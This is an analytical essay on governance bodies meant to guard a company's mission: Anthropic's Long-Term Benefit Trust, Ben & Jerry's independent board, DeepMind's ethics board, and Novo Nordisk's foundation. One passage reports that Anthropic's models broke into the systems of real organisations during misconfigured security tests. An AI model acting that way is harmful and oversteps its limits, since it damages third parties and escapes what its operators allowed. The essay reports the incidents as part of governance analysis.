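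The committee has some reason to refuse a nominee it dislikes. With the seat empty, the board can split three against three, and a tied motion fails. Managers run the company from day to day, so they usually benefit when the board cannot act. They would benefit more if the chief executive's casting vote has survived the listing. Once in office, though, the seventh director is unusually secure and could disappoint both sides, because neither the Trust nor the founders, acting alone, can remove that person.

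### Removing the chief executive

If the trustees wanted to replace Anthropic's chief executive, they could not dismiss him themselves. They would first have to persuade the three directors whose seats they control, or replace those directors with people who agree. If all seven directors attended the meeting, those three votes would be one short of a majority, so the trustees would also need the vote of the seventh director or of one of the directors the founders elected.

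If the seventh seat is empty, a vote on the chief executive's job may depend on whether he stays in the meeting. With all six directors present, three votes are not a majority. If he leaves because of his conflict of interest, five directors remain and three votes are enough. An empty seat helps managers on most questions, but in this case it could lead to the chief executive's removal, so he has a reason to stay if the bylaws allow it.

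The founders could not use their 50.1% to reverse a dismissal directly, because the board appoints the chief executive. They could elect three directors who wanted him back, but those directors would also need a fourth vote. Only "continuing" founders have a vote in Founder LLC, and it is unclear whether a dismissed founder would keep his. The remaining six could organise the opposition even without his vote.

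The founders would probably have the staff's support at the outset, since they have worked with their colleagues for years and few employees are likely to have met a trustee. To avoid the fate of OpenAI's directors in 2023, Anthropic's trustees would need to give the staff a convincing explanation and a successor they would accept. The trustees would find it hard to look for that successor inside the company without a founder hearing of it.

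### Stopping a release

To stop a release, the trustees must know about it. The charter requires the company to tell them in advance about certain actions, and loops gives the examples of transferring a majority of the shares and transferring a sufficiently capable model. Offering customers access to a model on Anthropic's own servers might not count as a transfer, so the trustees may have to rely on briefings or on directors to learn of a release.

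They would then need four votes on a full board again. Managers normally decide when to release a model, so a tied vote lets the release go ahead. If the company's rules required the board to approve each release, a tie would block it. But a chief executive with a casting vote could break the tie and approve the release, since he has no personal conflict of interest in an ordinary product decision. Such a rule would be much more useful to the Trust if it also abolished the casting vote.

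The most promising route is through the board's safety and risk committee. The Standard lists its members as Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the Trust chose. They can ask for test results weeks before a launch and question the people who produced them, and managers would find it awkward to launch while the committee was waiting for an answer. OpenAI's committee has delayed models in this way, but it can also order a halt if managers stop cooperating, whereas Narasimhan and Liddell would have to take the matter to the full board.

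Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told La Nación that the Trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point. It cannot decide what directors or managers do each day. If it disagrees with them, it has to go to the trouble of removing directors, and it may not be able to remove a majority.

### Overruling or ending the Trust

The 2023 "failsafe" let a supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' agreement. The required majority rose as the Trust gained more seats, because by then the company would have had time to correct early mistakes and the stakes would be higher.

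By November 2025 the threshold had reached 85% of the voting power, according to Longterm Wiki. An alternative route involved the consent of holders of 75% of the founders' voting stock, possibly together with that of other shareholders. An 85% threshold is hard to reach if ownership is spread among shareholders who disagree, because holders of more than 15% of the votes can block it. It offers less protection if the founders and a few large investors hold most of the votes and agree.

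The charter changed again in September 2026. In the new version, loops found no provision that would let other shareholders overrule the Trust. Class T stock could be converted into ordinary shares, but only if the Trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. From this loops inferred that any way of ending the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The 85% rule may have moved there, or the company may have dropped it.

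Since the listing, a different group has been able to overrule the trustees. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving this power to the founders and employees acting together. This would explain why employees received Class E stock, which has no economic value and carries votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz's summary doesn't give the percentages required, which greatly affect how easily the trustees could be overruled. If four founders and half the employees are enough, a popular chief executive could probably assemble the votes within a week. But if the rule requires nearly all the founders, two or three who sided with the Trust could protect it.

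Whatever the percentages, the change protects the Trust from outsiders more than from insiders. In 2023 the obvious threat was a group of investors who wanted faster growth. Public shareholders now have little prospect of removing the Trust without the founders. But the trustees are supposed to check the decisions of the founders and staff, and at OpenAI it was founders and staff who reversed the dismissal. Anthropic's employees may be able to get their way by voting, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's did.

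The possibility of being overruled weakens the Trust long before anyone calls a vote. A trustee who expects the founders and employees to unite will hesitate to remove a director, and managers who notice will take the Trust less seriously. But many employees joined Anthropic because of its promises about safety. If managers openly broke one of those promises, many employees might side with the trustees, and the founders would then lack the votes to overrule them. The Trust is therefore in a stronger position when it can show staff evidence of a clear breach than when the dispute is over judgment or trust.

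Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share will disappear, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. The Standard reports that the board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms. Such a staggered board slows a hostile takeover, but it could also obstruct the Trust unless the charter exempts the Trust's own directors from Delaware's default rule against removal without cause.

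The company has also planned for the possibility that the Class T stock disappears or passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the public benefit purpose. But the law on public benefit corporations gives directors wide discretion, so these provisions would restrain them much less than a trust that can replace them.

### Advice and advance notice

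The Trust has never publicly forced a decision on Anthropic's managers, but it may have influenced them in other ways. Anthropic says the Trust's work includes advising the board and the company's leaders as well as choosing directors. *The Filing*, a post on the blog thesythesis.ai, adds that the trustees can ask for outside reviews of the company's risk reports, approve the reviewers and receive safety briefings. If this is accurate, regular contact gives the trustees a chance to object while managers can still change a plan.

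The trustees also reportedly advised Anthropic on the limited rollout of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company at first gave only to selected organisations. Of the known examples, this comes closest to influence over a release. But managers had their own reasons to be careful, including the prospect of being blamed for the first serious attack. The advice would be good evidence of influence if managers had planned a wider release and narrowed it after hearing from the Trust. If the trustees merely endorsed a plan they were shown, outsiders can conclude only that the company consults them.

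No trustee's testimony comparable to that of the OpenAI committee's chair has become public, and Anthropic has mostly described the Trust's purpose.

The trustees' choice of directors is easier to observe. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have run or helped to run very large organisations, and they can probably tell when a chief executive is avoiding a question. None of them made a career in AI safety. Trustees who expected to dispute test results might have picked at least one director who could interpret them without help. The appointments make more sense if the trustees mainly wanted a competent board for a company about to go public. That is a legitimate aim, but it is less ambitious than the one Anthropic set out in 2023.

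### The pause pledge and the test incidents

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules linking its models' abilities to the safeguards they needed. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, quotes the original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models' abilities outpaced the safeguards. The essay also reports that employees told one longtime critic more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, so that it could not steer towards the sirens.

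Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the pledge's timeline with the company's valuation. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge, $183 billion in September 2025, when the pledge still stood, and $380 billion by the time it removed the pledge. Tech Trenches does not claim that the valuation caused the change, and the sequence alone cannot show that it did.

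A serious argument for dropping the pledge is that a company that pauses alone may let less careful competitors take the lead, and then have less influence over how the industry treats the same danger. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic takes a similar position in its prospectus, treating a slowdown in development as something the whole industry must do. But the argument was also available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise anyway. Critics can fairly question the value of a promise of restraint if the company withdraws it as it becomes harder to keep.

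The Trust was designed to make sure that Anthropic balances investors' returns against the interests of everyone else. Removing the pledge raised that question directly, because the pledge was the company's best-known promise to accept a loss for the sake of safety. Under the original policy, the board would approve changes after consulting the Trust. If the company followed that procedure, the trustees heard of the removal in advance. Any advice they gave is not publicly known.

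The trustees may have agreed with the managers, objected privately and lost, or obtained some concession in the new text. The Trust's appointees did not yet form a majority of the board in February, but if the phase-in had ended in November 2024, that was because the trustees had not filled their seats. Whatever happened, they could have published their reasons. A short statement saying they had examined and supported the change would have shown that somebody without a financial interest found the argument convincing. Without one, observers should lower their estimate of the Trust's willingness to act, but only moderately, because a reasonable trustee could have favoured the new policy.

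In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some as early as April. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident. By then it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Few would dispute that such incidents fall within the Trust's purpose, but removing directors would have been a strange response to a testing error that managers were already correcting. The trustees had better options, such as asking for an outside review or pressing the board to fill its vacant seat with someone who understood the tests. Neither the date they learned of the break-ins nor anything they asked for afterwards is public. Their silence would count against them more if managers told them in April than if they found out in July with everyone else.

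### Whether the Trust is powerless

Critics have argued since 2024 that the Trust may have no real power, because shareholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish it under rules the company has not published. They add that Anthropic has never shown that the Trust could do something its shareholders opposed. The listing gives the critics a new argument, since the Trust now seems to need the founders' consent for its fourth director.

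Anthropic called the Trust an experiment in 2023 and said it was not ready to recommend it to others. The designers never claimed that the Trust was beyond challenge, and a trust that nobody could correct would also be dangerous. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied such "mission guardians", complained to Fortune (2026) about an earlier case in which the guardians could do great damage and nobody could easily remove them. The designers also expected the Trust to work mostly through directors who know that the trustees elected them. They expected these directors to raise the trustees' concerns without being ordered to, so that the trustees would rarely have to replace anyone.

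That reply is reasonable about the three seats. A chief executive who faces three directors he did not choose, two of them on the safety committee, has to answer questions he might otherwise avoid. The reply is weaker when managers are determined to carry out a decision, because the trustees then need a fourth vote and some confidence that the founders and employees will not overrule them.

Anthropic has also told different audiences different things about the Trust. It told the public that the Trust would keep the company to its mission when the stakes were highest. But when investors and clients asked in November 2023 whether Anthropic could have a crisis like OpenAI's, its general counsel, Brian Israel, said it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Both statements can be true if the Trust works slowly, through elections and advice. But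 the answer reassured investors because it meant that no outside body could suddenly remove the chief executive, which the trustees might need to do in an emergency.

The documents that could settle much of this argument were still unpublished in early October 2026. The trust agreement should contain the rules for choosing trustees and for ending the Trust, and loops hoped that Anthropic would release it as part of the listing. The Voting Agreement has received less attention. Shareholders use such agreements to promise one another how they will vote, and the September charter implies that the Trust is a party to this one. If the agreement obliges the trustees to vote for particular candidates, or for candidates whom someone else approves, the Trust might not be free to choose even its three directors.

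## Mission boards inside a company owned by another: Ben &amp; Jerry's and DeepMind

Anthropic's trustees can influence a decision only by choosing directors. The independent board of Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, could block some decisions directly. In 2021 it used that power against the wishes of the company's owner, the consumer goods group Unilever. Unilever undid the decision within a year, and by late January 2026 no independent director was left on the board. When the founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind sold it to Google in 2014, they also wanted a board to protect their mission, but they got much less.

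### The agreement of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and ran it partly to support causes they believed in. By 1999 the company's shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and buyers became interested. Unilever offered $43.60 a share in cash under a merger agreement attached to Cohen's court statement, *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022). To secure the deal, Unilever also accepted a board at the subsidiary that Unilever would not control.

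Fried and Reiter (2026) describe how the two sides divided the company's decisions in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the later disputes, so his view of who was right deserves some caution.

| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Finance and operations | Unilever and the chief executive |
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors in good faith |
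| Social mission | The board has "primary responsibility" but must work with the chief executive |
| Licensing and other uses of the brand name | The chief executive, but the board can block an act that a majority reasonably finds inconsistent with the brand's "essential integrity" |
| Charitable giving | The board |
| Everything else | Unilever |

The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who elected their own successors, and only a majority of them could request an independent director's removal. Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could also sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it broke the agreement. The board therefore had secure seats and money for lawyers, which many holders of reserve powers lack. But the company's staff all reported to a chief executive Unilever had chosen.

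The governing documents listed eleven social priorities, including sustainable farming, support for non-profit groups and opposition to a growth hormone given to dairy cows. The mission could "evolve" if it stayed consistent with its history, and the charter described it as "progressive" and "nonpartisan". Reasonable people could easily disagree about whether a new cause met these conditions.

### Two decades without a public fight

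Between 2000 and 2020 the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private. The board released flavours in support of Barack Obama's presidency and action on climate change, and Unilever tolerated them. The independent directors sometimes considered suing but did not.

In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board's later court complaint, the board objected that the closure would devastate the local economy and conflict with the social mission, and Unilever dropped the plan. If that account is accurate, the board influenced a decision that looks operational and so belonged to Unilever. The vague boundary between the board's powers and Unilever's worked in the board's favour, perhaps because Unilever stood to lose more from a public quarrel than it would have saved by closing one factory.

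The board's power probably affected Unilever's conduct in these years, although most of the evidence comes from people who were later in litigation. Neither side yet knew what would happen if the board blocked something Unilever badly wanted.

### Sales in Israeli-occupied territory

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. He sold it in Israel and in the territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end sales in the territories. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a non-profit research group and became the board's chair in 2018, took a strong interest in the issue.

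In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Three months later the company removed the territories from Zinger's licence, but he kept selling there. Israeli law forbids businesses from refusing customers because of where they live, so he could not easily stop selling in the settlements without also stopping in Israel. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

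The board's best legal argument rested on its power to block licences that damaged the brand. Renewing Zinger's licence required the company's consent, and the agreement required only that a majority of the board reach its view reasonably. Fried and Reiter argue that the board went too far, because the historical mission had nothing to do with the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and a boycott was hardly nonpartisan. They also point out that in 2000 Ben & Jerry's had promised to help Unilever sell its ice cream in Israel. This is a good objection to calling the boycott part of the social mission, but a weaker one to the board's use of its power over licences, which did not depend on the list of priorities. No court decided the question.

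Unilever's control of operations was evident on the day of the announcement. The board had approved a text that did not mention any future in Israel, but the chief executive had a sentence added saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in the country "through a different arrangement". His version appeared on the company's website, and the board had to send its own statement to NBC News.

The announcement caused a backlash against Unilever. At least six American states told their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value within days. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. It is hard to say how much of this loss the announcement caused, because Unilever also published disappointing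 results that July and upset investors the next winter with an unsuccessful attempt to buy part of the drug company GSK.

Zinger sued both companies. In June 2022, when his license had about six months left, Unilever settled by permanently giving him everything he needed to run the business, including the Hebrew brand name and the right to register an Arabic one. Ben & Jerry's kept the English name. Zinger now owned the business, and the board could not remove him.

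The board could stop its chief executive from granting a licence, but it was much less clear that it could stop Unilever from transferring the business. Unilever relied on its authority over finance and operations, while the board relied on a clause forbidding Unilever to do anything that prevented the board from fulfilling its obligations. Both readings were arguable, but Unilever completed the transfer before a judge had considered either.

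### The first lawsuit and its settlement

The board voted 5–2 on 1 July 2022 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against, Fortune (2022) reported. Unilever responded that the deal had already closed. In August a federal judge refused to block it because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, although the merger agreement stated that any breach would cause irreparable damage and entitle Ben & Jerry's to an injunction.

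The board also complained that Unilever had stopped paying the independent directors. The two sides settled in December 2022. Zinger kept the business, so Unilever won the main dispute, but the board secured money for related causes. Unilever agreed to pay $2.5 million in each of the next two years to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose. Unilever could reject her choices only on reasonable grounds. Under a later amendment, it also promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or otherwise benefit the farmers who grow them.

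The word "unreasonably" soon caused a new dispute. Mittal chose two organisations that supported a boycott of Israel, and Unilever refused to pay them. An arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that the refusal was reasonable. Mittal then chose two others with similar views, and Unilever refused again.

### The lawsuit of 2024 and the chief executive's departure

In November 2024 the board sued Unilever again, accusing it of breaking the settlement by refusing the donations, failing to pay for the almonds and blocking four attempts to speak publicly about Israel and Gaza. In early 2025 the board also alleged that Unilever had suppressed a statement about President Trump. Unilever denied the claims.

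Earlier in 2024, Unilever's chief executive, Hein Schumacher, had told Bloomberg that Unilever took no position on the war in Gaza, but that Ben & Jerry's had an independent board and "sometimes they give their views", as Fortune (2024) recalled when the board sued. If the board's account is right, Unilever was preventing the board from giving those views. The directors were responsible for the mission, but employees who reported to the chief executive controlled the accounts and passwords, so Ben & Jerry's could publish nothing in its own name without their cooperation.

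That made the chief executive's loyalties important. In March 2025 Ben & Jerry's told the court that Unilever had decided to remove the brand's chief executive, David Stever, because he had supported its activism. Unilever disputed this. It said it had repeatedly tried to involve the board and regretted that a confidential conversation about an employee's career had become public.

The board had a right to be consulted about the chief executive, but no veto. Even if Unilever had consulted nobody, a court could probably have done little more than order it to consult the board, after which Unilever could have made the same decision. Stever left, and his successors will know that Unilever can remove them and that the board cannot protect them, so they are likely to side with Unilever whenever the two disagree.

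Greenfield resigned from Ben & Jerry's in September 2025. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that the company had spoken out for more than twenty years under Unilever, partly because of the merger agreement, and had now lost that independence. Unilever had become less willing to accept trouble, although the agreement had not changed.

### The contest over seats

Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would separate its ice cream brands from the group. Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, notes that the plan immediately raised doubts about what would happen to Ben & Jerry's. The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which includes Ben & Jerry's, became independent in December 2025, and Unilever kept 19.9% of the shares.

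Magnum changed the subsidiary's bylaws as the separation took effect. The new bylaws limited independent directors to nine years, including years already served. This disqualified Mittal, a director since 2008, and two others. The remaining independent directors were required to sign Magnum's code of business integrity and resigned instead. Six of the eight directors had left by late January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), and the two who stayed had links to the parent company.

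The merger agreement restricted the owner's right to remove an independent director. Magnum could answer that it had removed nobody and had only decided who was eligible to serve. It told Reuters that the changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", as Marrow reported in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. The former directors called the changes corporate overreach. If an owner may freely set eligibility conditions and apply them to past service, the restriction on removal gives independent directors very little protection.

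The departures also disrupted succession, because independent directors were supposed to elect one another and none remained to do it. Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair, who would then choose the others. Those directors may prove independent-minded, but they will owe their seats indirectly to the company they are supposed to restrain.

Unilever had meanwhile attacked Mittal's record as chair. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) lists Unilever's accusations, including that she created a "toxic" workplace, breached confidentiality, and wasted resources by, for example, opposing a switch to cheaper ingredients. The foundation is a party to the dispute, so its summary may not be fair to Unilever. Mittal sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026. She alleges that it threatened to tell the public she was leaving over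 financial misconduct unless she stepped down voluntarily, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026).

The foundation is a separate charity that had received about $5 million a year from Ben & Jerry's. Unilever cut off the money in June 2025, saying the trustees had resisted an audit. In March 2026 the foundation won permission to join the board's lawsuit.

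The former directors and the foundation then opposed dismissal in the ice cream company's name as well as their own. Their June 2026 brief, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, lists Ben & Jerry's as the first plaintiff. Judge Kevin Castel dismissed most of the claims on 21 August. He held that neither the independent directors nor the foundation had the right to sue on the company's behalf, as DairyReporter explained in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). Claims about payments and board governance survived, mainly against Magnum.

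The owner has therefore won most of the contest so far, but the legality of the new bylaws is still open. The ruling also exposes a weakness in the right to sue, because an owner that gains control of a subsidiary's board may also control who can bring claims in the subsidiary's name, including claims against the owner. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the case would decide whether the brand "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with".

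### How an owner contests a vague power

Many of these disputes began with an act that concerned both operations and the board's responsibilities. A cheaper recipe saves money, which is an operational matter, but it may also damage the brand. A post about Gaza can express the social mission and also drive away customers. Whoever controls operations can classify such an act as operational and carry it out. The board then has to persuade a judge that the classification was wrong, which may take years.

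A more precise agreement would have helped the board. The parties could have required the board's written consent before anyone sold the brand in any country, and made any sale without that consent void. They could also have given the board its own employee and a website that the chief executive did not control. Precise terms have limits, because nobody in 2000 could have listed every issue that might matter in 2021, and an owner can find a way around a list. But the board most needed precise terms for acts that a court could not easily undo, such as selling part of the business.

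OpenAI's safety committee has a similar difficulty, because "safety and security" could cover many decisions that managers would call commercial. If the committee has the right of prior approval that California's memorandum describes, it is better placed than the Ben & Jerry's board, because it would not have to contest a deal that had already closed.

### DeepMind's search for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They hoped to build artificial general intelligence and thought it might be dangerous. When Google bought the company in January 2014, the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale.

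In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to his sources, it gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core technology for general intelligence, whenever DeepMind created it. On paper this was a larger power than any Ben & Jerry's had. But it would apply only after a breakthrough that might be decades away, and people could dispute whether it had happened. The companies did not publish the agreement or name the board's members.

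A safety council for DeepMind met at least once. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, describes a 2015 meeting at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, that left Musk convinced the council was a sham. He helped found OpenAI later that year. It is unclear whether the council met again, and no decision by it is publicly known.

DeepMind's leaders then looked for protection in a different legal form. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had negotiated with Google for years. One of their proposals was a structure like those nonprofits use, because they believed no single company should control very powerful AI. Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Olson reported that a body of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

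Google's reasons are not well documented, but they can be inferred. It was paying for most of the research. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent group wrote off a £1.1 billion debt that year. Google also used DeepMind's work in its own products. A separate DeepMind might have kept spending Google's money while refusing to let Google use the results. DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with, because they had already sold their shares and depended on Google's computers. They could have resigned, but Google would have kept the technology. Ben & Jerry's founders, by contrast, had negotiated their detailed terms before the sale, when Unilever still needed their agreement.

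In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. The combined Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs, builds the Gemini models and is at the centre of Google's business. It has an internal Responsibility and Safety Council, a separate council, led by Legg, on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and a Frontier Safety Framework that matches safeguards to models' dangerous abilities. People who understand the models well run these councils and may catch many problems. But they work for Google, whose senior management can overrule them or rewrite the framework.

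In 2014 DeepMind's leaders reportedly secured a commitment that nobody would use their technology for military purposes. In 2024 about 200 employees signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with armed forces, and in February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to build weapons from its AI principles. An ethics board with a published agreement and the right to sue might still have failed to stop that change, but it could have made Google defend it in court.

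### The case for guardians whom investors can dismiss

Fried and Reiter, by contrast, think the Ben & Jerry's board had too much power and that OpenAI has repeated the mistake. They study what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who choose their own successors and may sacrifice investors' profits for a social purpose. They find only three companies where such guardians and outside investors were sharply at odds by design: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

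Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all push for growth. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much, damaging both investors and their own mission. Nobody can measure progress towards a goal such as benefiting humanity, so guardians can't be rewarded for achieving it or easily shown to have failed. They are "agents without principals". Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in the settlements but instead made them permanent. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 because they did not trust him, but he returned and most of them left. Several researchers who cared about safety later left too, some to found competitors.

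Fried and Reiter therefore prefer guardians whom a large majority of investors can dismiss, as Anthropic's original design allowed. They call this power a kill switch and expect that investors will rarely need it. Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians to drop a plan if investors strongly dislike it. This reverses the roles in Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, because the guardians hold the reserve power but are the ones who give way.

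A kill switch that deters guardians from unreasonable plans may also deter them from necessary ones. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it makes guardians more likely to do too little and would "substantially degrade" their ability to protect society. They argue that investors would not use it when humanity was really at risk, partly for fear of public criticism and government intervention.

That reply assumes investors would recognise the danger in time. Before a release the evidence is usually disputed, and much of it comes from managers who want to go ahead. Investors may also see the risk and accept it, since they would collect the profits while the public bore most of the harm. Guardians are useful mainly when investors would rather continue, which is also when an exit controlled by investors is least reliable. Anthropic's listing, which came after the paper, seems to have moved the exit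 to its founders and employees, whom the trustees are also supposed to check.

The two failures also support a different diagnosis, because in both the guardians had strong formal rights but little control over the people and assets that would carry out their decisions. Unilever disposed of the Israeli business without the board's consent, and OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Guardians who could have made their decisions last might have harmed investors more, but they would not have achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter answer a related point about Magnum's new bylaws by writing that the bylaws' legality is in dispute and that everyone had treated the directors as impossible to remove for more than four years. This shows that the directors could impose costs on Unilever during that time, but not that they could get their way.

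Three companies are too few to separate the effect of the structure from that of the people involved. Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked tolerably for twenty years before it failed. Fried and Reiter see this as a warning that later guardians may behave in ways the founders never imagined, although Fried thinks OpenAI's current directors are unlikely to do anything drastic soon. But the same applies to owners, since Unilever became less tolerant as its management and investors changed.

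*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that a subsidiary with a social purpose is dangerously exposed to a parent with other motives, and that the law should impose trustee-like duties on the parent. Such duties would have given the Ben & Jerry's directors a claim that did not depend on the wording of one contract. The claim would still have needed someone with standing to bring it and a judge willing to act before Unilever completed the sale.

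## Charitable owners that replaced the board: Novo Nordisk and Hershey

At Ben & Jerry's, the people guarding the mission faced an owner that wanted profits, but some companies are controlled by charities. A foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the obesity drug Wegovy, and a charitable trust that supports a school controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker. Both usually let the board and managers run the company. But the trust replaced most of Hershey's directors in 2007, the foundation did the same at Novo Nordisk in 2025, and nobody undid either change.

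### More votes than capital

Novo Nordisk has two classes of shares. Each A share carries 100 votes, and each B share carries 10. The B shares trade in Copenhagen and New York. Novo Holdings, an investment company wholly owned by the Novo Nordisk Foundation, has all the A shares and some of the B shares. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* lists Novo Holdings' shareholdings in November 2024.

| Shares | Part of the capital | Part of the votes |
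|---|---|---|
| A shares, all with Novo Holdings | 24.07% | 76.02% |
| B shares with Novo Holdings | 3.98% | 1.26% |
| Novo Holdings in total | 28.05% | 77.28% |
| All other shares | 71.95% | 22.72% |

Electing directors takes a simple majority, so the foundation can fill every shareholder-elected seat on its own. But amending the articles of association, the company's basic rules, takes two-thirds of both the votes cast and the capital represented at the meeting. The foundation holds only 28% of the capital, so it cannot amend them alone if most other shareholders are represented.

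No outsider can buy control of Novo Nordisk, because the foundation's articles, which the Danish authority for foundations has approved, forbid it to sell the A shares or give up their extra votes. A bidder who bought every other share would still have less than a quarter of the votes.

The foundation's purposes are to give the Novo companies a stable basis for their business and research, and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Dividends from the company help pay for the foundation's grants. Unlike Anthropic's trust, which has no economic stake, the foundation loses money when the company does badly.

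### How foundation-owned companies usually fare

Foundations also control the shipping group Maersk and the brewer Carlsberg. Economists had some reason to expect such companies to do badly, because a foundation's board members do not get rich if the company prospers and the company's managers need not fear a takeover. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has tested this expectation with co-authors.

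*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared foundation-owned companies with other companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found no sign that the foundation-owned ones performed worse. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with those that had other kinds of owner. The foundations kept their companies longer and replaced managers less often, and their companies borrowed less and survived longer.

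The low turnover of managers may mean that foundations are patient owners who keep a good chief executive after one bad year, or that they are lax owners who keep a poor one for too long. Long survival is ambiguous too, because a company with little debt and no risk of takeover can survive for decades without being especially well run. The studies of financial performance are evidence against lax ownership on average, but not in every case.

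Selection makes all these comparisons harder to interpret. A founder is more likely to leave a company to a foundation if the company is profitable and looks likely to last, and may have to sell one that is struggling. Many foundation-owned companies had therefore already survived their riskiest years before the foundation took over. Researchers can compare companies of similar size and age in the same industry, but they cannot observe everything the founder knew.

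Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) avoided part of this problem in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* by comparing foundation-owned companies with one another. They studied 113 of them in Denmark between 2003 and 2008 and measured "managerial distance", the degree to which the foundation's leadership is separate from the company's. Distance is low if, for example, the same people sit on both boards. The companies with more distance performed better. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a separate foundation board judges the company by its results, much as an outside investor would, whereas people who sit on both boards may become attached to plans they helped to make.

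The causation could also run the other way. A foundation has little reason to involve itself in a company that is doing well, and may put its own people on the board when results deteriorate, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did.

### The break at Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk's directors serve one-year terms, so the foundation could have replaced any shareholder-elected director at any annual meeting. It normally remained separate from the board. Kasim Kutay, who runs Novo Holdings, was a director, but no one had ever chaired the foundation and the company at the same time.

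Wegovy, which came out in 2021, made Novo Nordisk the most valuable company in Europe. The company then lost ground in the United States to Eli Lilly and to pharmacies that mixed cheaper copies, partly because it could not make enough of the drug. It issued several profit warnings. In May 2025 the company announced that its chief executive would leave, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, began to attend board meetings as an observer. Gronholt-Pedersen (2025) reports in *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* that Sørensen pressed the board over the summer to name a successor faster. The board chose Mike Doustdar, who began a large round of layoffs.

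The foundation and the board then disagreed about the board's composition. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on 21 October that the board had proposed adding some new skills while keeping continuity, but the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". The chair, Helge Lund, said the directors had taken the foundation's majority of votes into account and decided to call an extraordinary meeting of shareholders. Lund, his deputy Henrik Poulsen and five independent directors would not stand for election, while Kutay and the four employee-elected directors would remain on the board.

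Sørensen explained the change by saying that the old board had been "too slow in recognizing" changes in the market for obesity drugs, BioPharma Dive reported. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed that he chair the company for two or three years, support Doustdar's plans and find a long-term successor. It did not want to wait for the annual meeting in March. Sørensen would remain chair of the foundation but give up the chair of Novo Holdings.

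Although the foundation was well prepared, one of its candidates, the former Pfizer head of research Mikael Dolsten, withdrew for personal reasons the day before the meeting. The foundation left the seat empty until March.

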